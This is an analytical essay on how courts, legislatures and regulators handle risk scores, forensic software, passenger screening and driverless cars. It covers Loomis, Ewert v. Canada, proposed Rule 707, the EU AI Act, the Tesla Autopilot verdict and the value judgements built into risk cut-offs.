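Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. At a federal trial, the side offering expert evidence must show the judge that the evidence rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, applied reliably to the case. The other side can question the expert about error rates, and the judge can keep the evidence from the jury. Many states use the same or a similar test.

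The Wisconsin court didn't consider the argument, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The federal rules have the same exception, which also covers bail hearings. The exception exists because judges are supposed to consider the whole person, using letters from relatives and other material that wouldn't be allowed at a trial. But it applies to risk scores too, so nobody has to show that a score works before the judge reads it.

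A New Jersey murder case shows how much a reliability hearing can matter. Prosecutors wanted to use a DNA match from TrueAllele, a program with about 170,000 lines of secret code. The company offered to let the defence see the code only under tight restrictions. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), an appeals court ordered the company to disclose the code to the defence's experts, because the defence needed it to challenge the program's reliability at the hearing. A protective order barred the experts from passing on what they saw. Loomis had no such hearing, although Northpointe's formula could have been disclosed in the same way without giving it to competitors.

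### A proposed rule for machine evidence

Even at trial, the federal rules have a gap. If an expert relies on an algorithm, the judge can examine its reliability as part of the expert's method, but the rules are less clear if a non-expert presents the result. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Furman, gives the example of a face match introduced by a witness who only "pressed the button". Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) quotes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

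Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence to meet the standards for expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed, and took comments from August 2025 to February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the term "machine-generated evidence" could cover routine location data and surveillance footage. Others feared that only wealthy parties could afford the experts. The American Civil Liberties Union, by contrast, told the committee that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

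In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Furman reports that the committee decided not to publish the new version for comment until it had consulted technical experts.

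It heard from them in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Proposed Rule 707 is therefore not in force and may never be. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

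Adopting the draft rule would do little for people like Loomis. Risk-scoring tools fit its definition of artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for a goal set by humans. But the exception for sentencing would still apply, and federal rules don't bind state courts, which handle most sentencing in America.

The draft's explanatory note could be useful anyway. It tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether the other side knows enough about how it works. A sentencing judge could ask a probation officer the same questions without waiting for a rule. For COMPAS in Wisconsin in 2016, the answer to the question about validation would have been no.

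### Canada's duty to check

The Wisconsin court said judges should be warned about the missing validation, but two years later Canada's highest court ruled that a similar lack of validation broke the law.

Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The prison service had assessed him with five tools that estimate the risk of reoffending or measure psychopathy. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* explains that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and chance of escorted leave. Researchers had developed the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for people like him.

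Some of the tools Ewert challenged had published scoring rules, so he didn't face the same kind of secrecy as Loomis. His dispute was over research that the prison service had never done. According to Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, the service responded to his complaint by admitting it had concerns about using the tools on Indigenous prisoners and saying it would get an independent opinion, but it never got one. In 2005 it closed the complaint and promised to review its assessments. A judge and an appeal court relied on that promise when they dismissed his case in 2007. His next lawsuit revealed that the service had never completed the research.

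Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty covers test results as well as facts such as a prisoner's age. The service had broken the law because it had known for years of concerns that its tests might be inaccurate for Indigenous people and had not adequately addressed them. Ewert, the prisoner who brought the case, didn't have to prove that the tests were inaccurate, which would have been almost impossible without access to thousands of other prisoners' records.

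The court gave him less than he had asked for. It declared that the service had broken its duty, and said that the service would have to research the tools if it wanted to keep them, and perhaps change or drop them depending on the results. But it didn't order the service to stop using them, and it rejected his claims under the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights, partly because he hadn't shown that the tools actually were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners.

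In their paper *Ewert v. Canada*, the lawyers Hill and Wolfe see another benefit in the case, since Canada's prison system is so opaque that outsiders get a glimpse of such decisions only through lawsuits. But it took Ewert 18 years, which is too slow for lawsuits to be the normal way of finding out whether a tool has been validated.

The Canadian approach puts the burden on the organisation with the data. If Wisconsin had a similar statute and its courts read it the same way, Loomis could have asked for a local validation study even if the formula stayed secret. He would still have needed the formula to find a mistake in his own score.

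### Passengers, matches and secret criteria

The EU's main ruling on passenger screening came in a case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, rather than by a person the system had flagged. The group challenged Belgium's version of an EU law on passenger name records, which are the information airlines hold about a booking, such as the route, payment method, contact details and baggage. Airlines send these records to a government unit, which compares them with police databases and with preset criteria meant to pick out unknown terrorists and serious criminals.

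In a June 2022 ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the automated checks had flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, but that staff had passed on only 0.11% of passengers to other authorities after reviewing the matches. Of every 1,000 passengers, the checks flagged about six, and staff rejected about five of those.

The court let the law stand but interpreted it narrowly. Among its conditions were these:

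- Authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review.
- The criteria have to take account of facts that point away from suspicion as well as towards it.
- A person has to review every match individually before the authorities act on it.
- Governments can't keep every passenger's data for five years, as the text of the law had allowed. After six months they need objective evidence that a particular passenger may be a risk.

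The court objected to self-learning systems partly because they can undermine the right to contest a decision. If nobody can explain why a program flagged a passenger, she can't challenge the match effectively. The ruling's wording may still allow some use of machine learning. For example, analysts might use it to find a pattern in old data, then turn the pattern into a fixed rule and approve it themselves. That rule wouldn't change on its own, so it might be allowed if they could explain it.

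Under the ruling, the authorities don't have to show the criteria to a passenger who complains to them, but she must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine all the evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them. The passenger must be able to examine it too, unless that would threaten state security.

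This is a sensible way to protect criteria that an attacker could exploit, but it works only if the passenger knows that a match affected her. If border police stop her for ten minutes, she may assume that they chose her at random. The ruling still led Belgium's Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the national law in 2023.

American passengers can see and contest less. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, travelled to Sudan on business in 2009. He says FBI agents told him there that he was on the No Fly List, questioned him about his mosque, and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He refused. He says the United Arab Emirates later imprisoned and tortured him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013, arguing among other things that the government had not given him proper notice of why he was listed or a fair way to contest it.

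In 2016, while the case was under way, the government took him off the list without explaining why it had put him on or removed him. It then asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that there was nothing left to decide. An official stated that the government wouldn't put him back on the list "based on the currently available information".

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit continue because the official's statement didn't rule out listing Fikre again if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. The justices didn't decide whether the listing was lawful or order the government to reveal its reasons. After the ruling, an agency can't end such a case simply by deleting the name. Otherwise, it could prevent courts from reviewing any listing by removing whoever sued.

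Seeing Secure Flight's code would not have helped Fikre, because the program would have been working correctly when it matched him to the list. His dispute was with the people who chose the names on it. Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who can't board a plane have been able to ask whether they are on the No Fly List, and may receive an unclassified summary of whatever reasons the government is willing to release. People whom TSA only selects for extra searches aren't entitled to this information.

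### How a crash victim's lawyers found the data

Lawsuits over cars give victims a much stronger right to evidence. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other and question its employees under oath. But that works only if the company admits the data exist.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot is driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road, so the case isn't about an ADS like Waymo's.

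Benavides's family and Angulo wanted to know what the car had detected. Tesla said it didn't have some of the key data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along, but denied hiding it. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected the obstacles ahead and still hadn't stopped. Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

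Judge Beth Bloom first had to decide whether a jury should hear the case. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes her 70-page opinion, which largely rejected the argument that only the driver was to blame and held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective. A jury had cleared Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. This was the first such trial with a victim who wasn't in the Tesla and had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

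In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

Tesla has appealed and maintains that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026). In its request for a new trial, it also argued that the judge should have kept the evidence about the missing data from the jury because it was prejudicial. Tesla has a point, because a jury angry about missing data may punish a company for that instead of for the car's design. In September 2026, the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough to find that Autopilot was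 defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict on 9 November, so the result could change (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Even if Tesla wins, the public now knows much more about this crash than about most others. But few cases reach trial. Stempel notes that many similar lawsuits against Tesla ended without one, and settlements usually keep the evidence private. A verdict on one crash also can't show how often Autopilot fails, because lawyers pick cases with serious injuries and a good chance of winning.

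The data problem would be at least as serious with a driverless taxi, because nobody in the car could say what had happened at the controls and a victim would depend even more on the operator's recordings. Benavides's family had a chip to recover and the money to pay a specialist. Requiring companies to preserve crash data and give it to victims in a readable form would be fairer than relying on victims to find someone who can recover it.

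### Three laws, and who sees what

Legislatures can prevent some of this litigation by requiring disclosure in advance, as Idaho did in 2019 for pretrial risk tools. The public must be able to inspect, audit and test the documents, data and records used to build and validate such a tool. Defendants can see all the data and calculations behind their own scores. The tool's maker can't use trade secrecy to withhold this material from a party to a criminal case.

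The law therefore gives defendants the access that Loomis lacked, and gives researchers the access that outsiders lacked with OASys in England. But it doesn't require an audit or a passing result, so a county could publish a poor validation study and keep using the tool. A company could also refuse to sell in Idaho, though the state could manage without it because simple points scores are easy to build.

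The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much broader. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. Its high-risk category includes other tools that police or similar authorities use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, AI that helps judges apply the law to a case, and many border control systems. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, write technical documentation, keep logs, meet accuracy standards and allow for human oversight. In most of these fields, they certify their own compliance.

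In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. Public authorities using older systems have until August 2030. A Dutch or Spanish prisoner assessed with such a tool therefore can't yet rely on the Act's main protections.

Once the EU rules apply, people will be able to ask the organisation that made a decision about them to explain the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision. Regulators will get the technical documentation, and the source code if their other checks prove insufficient. Making the code a last resort partly addresses Google's earlier objection to source-code access. The public will be able to look up most high-risk systems in an EU database, but only officials will be able to read the entries for policing and border control.

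The Act may not cover some of the simplest tools. It applies to systems that infer how to produce an output, not to those that only follow rules written entirely by people. A points table that an officer adds up by hand might fall outside it, even though computers helped to choose the points. The Act also doesn't treat one-to-one face matching as high-risk if its only purpose is to confirm that someone is who she says she is.

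The Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly to cars. Instead, the EU must take those requirements into account when it writes future rules for approving vehicles before sale. Aviation security law has a similar arrangement for airport scanners. This avoids two sets of tests for one machine, but it means that a pedestrian hit by a driverless car can't use the Act's right to an explanation.

The United States has no comparable statute. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them, training staff and letting people appeal to a human. Agencies are supposed to stop using any system that doesn't comply, but an agency's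 own chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

PATTERN seems to fit the definition, since a prisoner's risk category determines whether he needs the warden's approval to use his credits. The memorandum covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to sentencing scores in state courts or to private companies such as Waymo. It also exempts national security systems. An administration can rewrite the memorandum without asking Congress. The current version replaced one from 2024 that called for agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out.

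| | Affected person | Regulator or overseer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho's 2019 law | All data and calculations behind his own score | No special body | Records used to build and validate the tool |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision | Technical documents, logs and, as a last resort, source code | A database entry, except for policing and border control |
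| US federal memorandum | A human review or appeal, where appropriate | The agency itself, with reports to the budget office | A yearly list of AI uses and summaries of waivers |

Idaho's law gives the affected person the most access to the algorithm, while the EU's gives the regulator the most. This difference suits the systems the laws cover. A defendant's lawyer can check a nine-item bail score in an afternoon, but she couldn't check border-control software, which a regulator with engineers might be able to do. The federal memorandum mostly leaves agencies to check themselves, which worked badly when DHS's privacy office was supposed to review TSA's face matching.

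None of the three would have helped Loomis. The European and federal rules don't apply in Wisconsin courts, and Idaho's law covers bail but not sentencing, where the same kind of score can affect years of a person's life. Any state could cover sentencing too by adopting Idaho's law without the word "pretrial".

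## Who decides what counts as the public interest?

A defendant in Idaho who obtains every calculation behind his bail score can see the cutoff between low and high risk. He can check that the clerk applied it correctly and that the score predicts as well as its makers claim, but he cannot determine from those checks whether the cutoff should have been higher.

### The value judgement inside a cut-off

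Suppose that wrongly flagging someone does harm A, missing someone does harm B, and a correct decision does no harm. If a person's risk is p, flagging him has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and leaving him alone has an expected cost of pB. Flagging is better when pB is larger than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to:

p > A/(A + B)

An agency that flags people at a cut-off of 20% is treating one miss as four times as bad as one false alarm, whether or not anybody there has thought about it. At 50% the two mistakes count equally, and at 5% a miss counts 19 times as much.

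The formula includes no harm from a correct flag. Someone who thinks detention also harms people who would have offended has to count A for everyone detained. The cut-off is then A/B, which is 25% if B is four times A.

We can sometimes work out the weights behind real cut-offs. Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, reports that Virginia's scores for drug and property crimes define low risk as a 10 to 15% chance of reoffending within three years. A 15% cut-off implies that a miss is nearly six times as bad as a false alarm, and a 10% cut-off implies nine times. These weights may reflect Virginia's target for freeing prison beds more than anyone's view of how bad each mistake is.

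Among men in federal prisons, 31% of those PATTERN rates low risk reoffend, compared with 59% of those it rates medium risk. The risk at the boundary is probably around 45%, so choosing that boundary means treating a low rating for someone who reoffends as about as bad as a medium rating for someone who doesn't. The federal measure of reoffending includes any new arrest, while Virginia counts only felony convictions, so missing someone who reoffends is more serious in Virginia.

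| Cut-off | Who set it | Is it public? | Weight of a miss against a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's score for drug and property crimes | State sentencing commission | Yes | About 6 to 9 |
| PATTERN, low to medium risk, men's general scale | Justice Department | Yes | Roughly 1 |
| COMPAS risk bands | The company | The bands are, the formula isn't | Unknown without a follow-up study |
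| Alarm on an airport body scanner | TSA | The required detection rate is classified | Unknown to the public |
| Braking for an object a driverless taxi can't identify | The company | No US rule requires it | Unknown to the public |

### May predicted risk lengthen a sentence?

In sentencing, people disagree about whether there should be a cut-off. If punishment is about desert, a sentence should fit the crime and the offender's blame for it, and what he might do later is irrelevant. Deterrence depends on the penalty that people expect, so lighter sentences for low-risk offenders could weaken it. A 50-year-old accountant with no criminal record who is considering fraud could guess that he would get a low risk score. But a judge who wants to rehabilitate an offender, or imprison him to protect the public, has to predict what he will do.

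Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, wants to combine these aims. He builds on *limiting retributivism*, the criminologist Norval Morris's 1974 argument that what an offender deserves should set the limits of a sentence, and other aims should determine the sentence within those limits. Under Slobogin's scheme, the legislature might decide that a certain kind of burglary deserves between one and three years. Every burglar would leave prison after one year unless a validated tool found a high risk of violent crime. A parole board of experts could then hold him for up to three years in total.

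The main aim of Slobogin's scheme is to reduce the number of people in prison. He argues that when risk isn't quantified, officials lock people up "just in case", particularly if they have to win elections. He cites a 1999 audit of three states' prisons, which estimated that about half the prisoners would go free if danger to the community were the only reason to hold them. He also thinks that if officials had to follow the tool, low scores would help many Black defendants, even if it wrongly rated more Black people than white people as high risk. *Structure* (2021), a chapter of his book *Just Algorithms*, adds that the scheme would give prosecutors less power in plea bargaining.

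One objection is that if one year is enough for the first burglar, the second serves two more years for something he hasn't done. Slobogin can answer that the second man still gets no more than he deserves, which works if desert is a range. Someone who thinks equally guilty people deserve equal sentences won't accept that answer. The disagreement matters in practice because of the tools' error rates. Among the men PATTERN flagged for violence, two out of three had no arrest for violence within three years, so most of the people held longer under a similar tool might never have hurt anyone.

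Christopher Lewis, another legal scholar, considers the usual objections to risk-based sentencing inconclusive, including those based on proportionality and algorithmic fairness. He objects instead that the people most likely to benefit from low scores tend to be better off, and he would direct shorter sentences towards the disadvantaged.

A more practical worry is that scores meant for leniency or treatment can end up counting against people, as happened in Virginia and Louisiana. Louisiana's parole rule is also nearly the reverse of Slobogin's. He would release everyone except those at high risk, while Louisiana refuses a hearing to everyone except those at low risk. A prisoner with a moderate score would be released under Slobogin's rule but kept in prison under Louisiana's, and no validation study can determine which rule is right.

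Using risk only to shorten sentences is easier to defend than using it to lengthen them, but the distinction means little unless people normally get the shorter sentence. Slobogin calls his claim a hypothesis that needs a fair test, and asks states to experiment.

### Leveson's warning about predictive tools

Two recent official reviews in England reached different conclusions. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, reviewed the criminal courts because of their backlog. In his overview of the *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts*, he puts the backlog at nearly 80,000 Crown Court cases in September 2025, with some trials listed into 2030. He recommends using AI to summarise evidence schedules, transcribe hearings and help schedule cases.

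According to Legal Cheek, he warned in the second part of his review, published in February 2026, that tools which forecast outcomes have too much potential for bias and shouldn't replace human judgement. He said AI should be used "solely to augment" human decisions.

The Independent Sentencing Review had taken a more favourable view in May 2025. According to McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, it proposed AI tools that would analyse people's behaviour and record of compliance to judge whether they were suitable for a community sentence. It suggested that officials might combine these tools with facial recognition to track people in public places. The government's AI plan for the justice system also lists predictive tools for risk assessment.

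The two positions are closer than they look, because almost every risk score in use leaves the final decision to a person. Leveson's test would allow OASys, the existing English system, and would have allowed COMPAS in Eric Loomis's case. But whoever sets the cut-off for a score's recommendation still makes a value judgement, and that judgement can influence the final decision. Judges in Wisconsin and Utah who saw a score moved towards its recommendation.

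Leveson made a clearer choice about interpreters. He would allow AI interpretation at preliminary hearings but not at trial or sentencing, where a mistake could do more harm. A critical response, *Reviewing the Leveson Review Part II*, calls the weight he gives to such concerns "somewhat performative" and quotes accuracy scores for current translation tools of 80% for Spanish and 57% for Vietnamese. A single rule for all languages would therefore give Vietnamese speakers much less accurate interpretation than Spanish speakers at preliminary hearings.

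### What is a search worth if nobody knows the threat?

An airport can't choose a cut-off in the same way, because nobody knows p. But it can work out how common attackers would have to be for its searches to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, screening produced a million false alarms for every attacker. If each leads to a 13-minute search, passengers lose about 25 years in total for each attacker caught. A bomb that kills 150 people, each with 40 years left, destroys 6,000 years of life, so on time alone the searches are easily justified.

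If there is one attacker every ten years instead of nine a year, the years lost to searches rise to about 2,200 per attacker. The searches are still worthwhile if every attacker would otherwise succeed. But if nine out of ten would fail anyway, because their bombs don't work or the police find them first, the searches save only 600 years per attacker, fewer than are lost. Both guesses about the number of attackers are consistent with years in which nobody sees one.

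Adding up minutes also ignores how intrusive searches are and who is searched. Someone who flies 20 times a year, with a 1% chance of a random search each time, will be searched about once every five years. A woman who flies as often but whose religious headwear sets off the scanner every time will be searched 20 times a year. Most people would think it fairer to spread the same number of searches across everybody than to concentrate them on a few people.

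TSA makes most of these choices itself and has good reason to keep some of them secret, but it doesn't need secrecy for choices about the burdens screening places on travellers. Congress could limit how much more often scanners may flag one group of travellers than another, or require a less intrusive alternative to a pat-down, without knowing the number of attackers. If TSA thought a limit would let weapons through, it could show its test results to members of Congress with clearance.

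### Safer than which driver?

The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed beyond that.

In Britain, Parliament set two safety aims for self-driving cars in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the detailed principles, explains that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads should be safer with them than without. British law already uses the phrase "careful and competent" to judge human drivers, and it means a higher standard than the average driver's.

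The transport secretary has to write the principles, and could set a higher standard than "competent and careful". In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard and others because they doubted the cars could meet this one. The Department for Transport proposes to stay at the minimum. It says that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would go beyond the new UN rules and delay the cars and their benefits.

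The first reason is weak, because the department admits that nobody has clearly defined "careful and competent" either. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, so the draft principles describe behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The agency that runs British driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for this. A standard above the minimum could be quite precise, such as half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers on the same roads, but a new company can't show before launch that it meets such a standard.

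The department assumes that cars that drive carefully and competently will make the roads safer overall. That is plausible, but Waymo's school-bus violations showed that careful, competent driving and safer roads don't always go together. The Act also requires an annual assessment of how the cars have performed, which would test the assumption.

The third reason, delay, is the most serious. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety offices, argues in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that the standard should be "progress, not perfection", since human drivers kill more than 36,000 people a year. Suppose driverless cars did a tenth of American driving and had 10% fewer deaths than human drivers over the same distance. They would save about 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths.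 Waiting for better cars would help only if early deployment slowed their improvement, perhaps because a bad crash turned the public against them.

But if those cars turned out to be 10% more dangerous, launching them two years early would cause the same number of deaths, 720. GHSA wants people to judge the technology on data from millions of miles, and a company that has just built its first cars has no such data. GHSA's argument is therefore a stronger case for letting Waymo expand than for letting an untested rival launch.

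The argument from consent concerns who bears the risk, since passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi but pedestrians don't choose to encounter one. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 12 people in cars and eight on foot each year. If driverless cars instead killed one person in a car and nine on foot, total deaths would halve, but walking would be more dangerous.

Pedestrians never individually agreed to share the roads with human drivers, so it would be inconsistent to require their individual consent for driverless cars. It is more reasonable to require that an accountable body approve the cars in public and that no group of road users end up worse off. Britain's Act meets the first requirement. The Act's second aim concerns road safety as a whole, so it wouldn't by itself rule out the outcome in the example city. Reporting deaths and injuries separately for pedestrians, cyclists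 and people in cars would at least show whether one group had become less safe.

### Why passing a cyclist matters more than the trolley problem

In the driving version of the trolley problem, a car that can't stop has to hit one person or swerve and hit another. Such crashes must be very rare, since Waymo's cars had about three crashes of any kind with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. The software also couldn't predict with certainty who would die, and braking hard would usually be the best option.

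Ordinary driving involves choices between safety and time on every trip. Suppose a company's fleet overtakes a million cyclists a year, and the company must decide once, in software, whether its cars squeeze past every cyclist or wait ten seconds for more room. If squeezing past injures five more cyclists a year, waiting prevents those injuries but adds about 2,800 hours to passengers' journeys, or 560 hours per injury prevented.

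If hitting a child is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car that minimizes expected harm should brake whenever the chance that a child is ahead exceeds about 0.01%. Perception software can rarely rule out a child with that much confidence, so the car might brake for paper bags and be hit from behind. Engineers have to improve the software or accept a higher cut-off, and how high to set it is partly an ethical question.

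Members of the public have views on these choices, but general principles only partly settle them. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund describes research on a self-driving city bus that included a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops. Participants broadly agreed on several "ethical red lines", including that the vehicles shouldn't take risks to save time or money. Taken literally, that rule would stop the bus from ever moving, since even at 20 miles an hour it takes some risk to save time. A regulator would have to ask people how much risk they would accept to save a given amount of time.

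### How well have the ways of deciding worked?

When legislators decide, voters can remove the people responsible. But legislators' record with cut-offs is poor so far. The case for Louisiana's parole rule rested partly on a claim that the parole board's figures didn't support, and Virginia's score didn't bring the fall in imprisonment that the state wanted. For driverless cars, Parliament set a minimum in the Act and left the details to a minister, which is more flexible but gives the minister most of the difficult choices.

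Publishing a threshold has the best record so far, though the evidence is only a few cases. Students could challenge Pennsylvania's commission because it had published its error counts. PATTERN's published reviews revealed racial gaps, and in 2022 the Justice Department moved the cut-offs. Outsiders could not have made the same argument about an airport scanner's alarm threshold or a self-driving taxi's braking.

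An impact assessment makes an organisation write down whom a system could harm before using it. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that companies adopt such statements themselves, together with codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers, because legislators have been slow to act. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues want English probation to have a published checklist that must be completed before any AI tool is adopted and that allows harmful tools to be withdrawn. A narrow assessment would miss effects like those they describe in Hertfordshire. Police officers there saved time when they tried using language models to write witness statements, but their colleagues and prosecutors had more work because they had to disclose every version.

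A requirement to assess is also easy to ignore, as the missing privacy review of TSA's face matching showed. Assessors can also use only the evidence that exists. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how people were affected when UK justice bodies used AI to help triage, advise on or decide their cases. In most evaluations, staff were asked whether AI saved them time.

Public deliberation gives people time to learn about a question before they answer it. This matters for driverless cars because most people start with the wrong facts. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 92% of people underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was less than half the true figure.

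Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues ran six workshops in three places on the British standard of "careful and competent" driving. Support was moderate, and grew when participants learned that the standard was higher than the average driver's. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and they described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than crash statistics. The draft principles do the same, so the workshops may have influenced them. But Parliament had fixed the minimum standard before the workshops took place. A wider consultation on the ten draft principles was due to close on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

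The remaining option is to refuse the tool. Legal Futures' *AI tools "too biased" for sentencing decisions* reports that a group of experts concluded such tools were too biased and inaccurate to use in deciding whether to imprison or release people. Refusal prevents a bad score from affecting decisions across a whole state, and it is the right answer when nobody can show that a tool works. But a judge without a score still has to decide how much risk justifies prison, and she may never state that threshold. A state that drops a tool could keep calculating the scores without showing them to judges, and use them to check whether decisions had become better, worse or just harder to examine.
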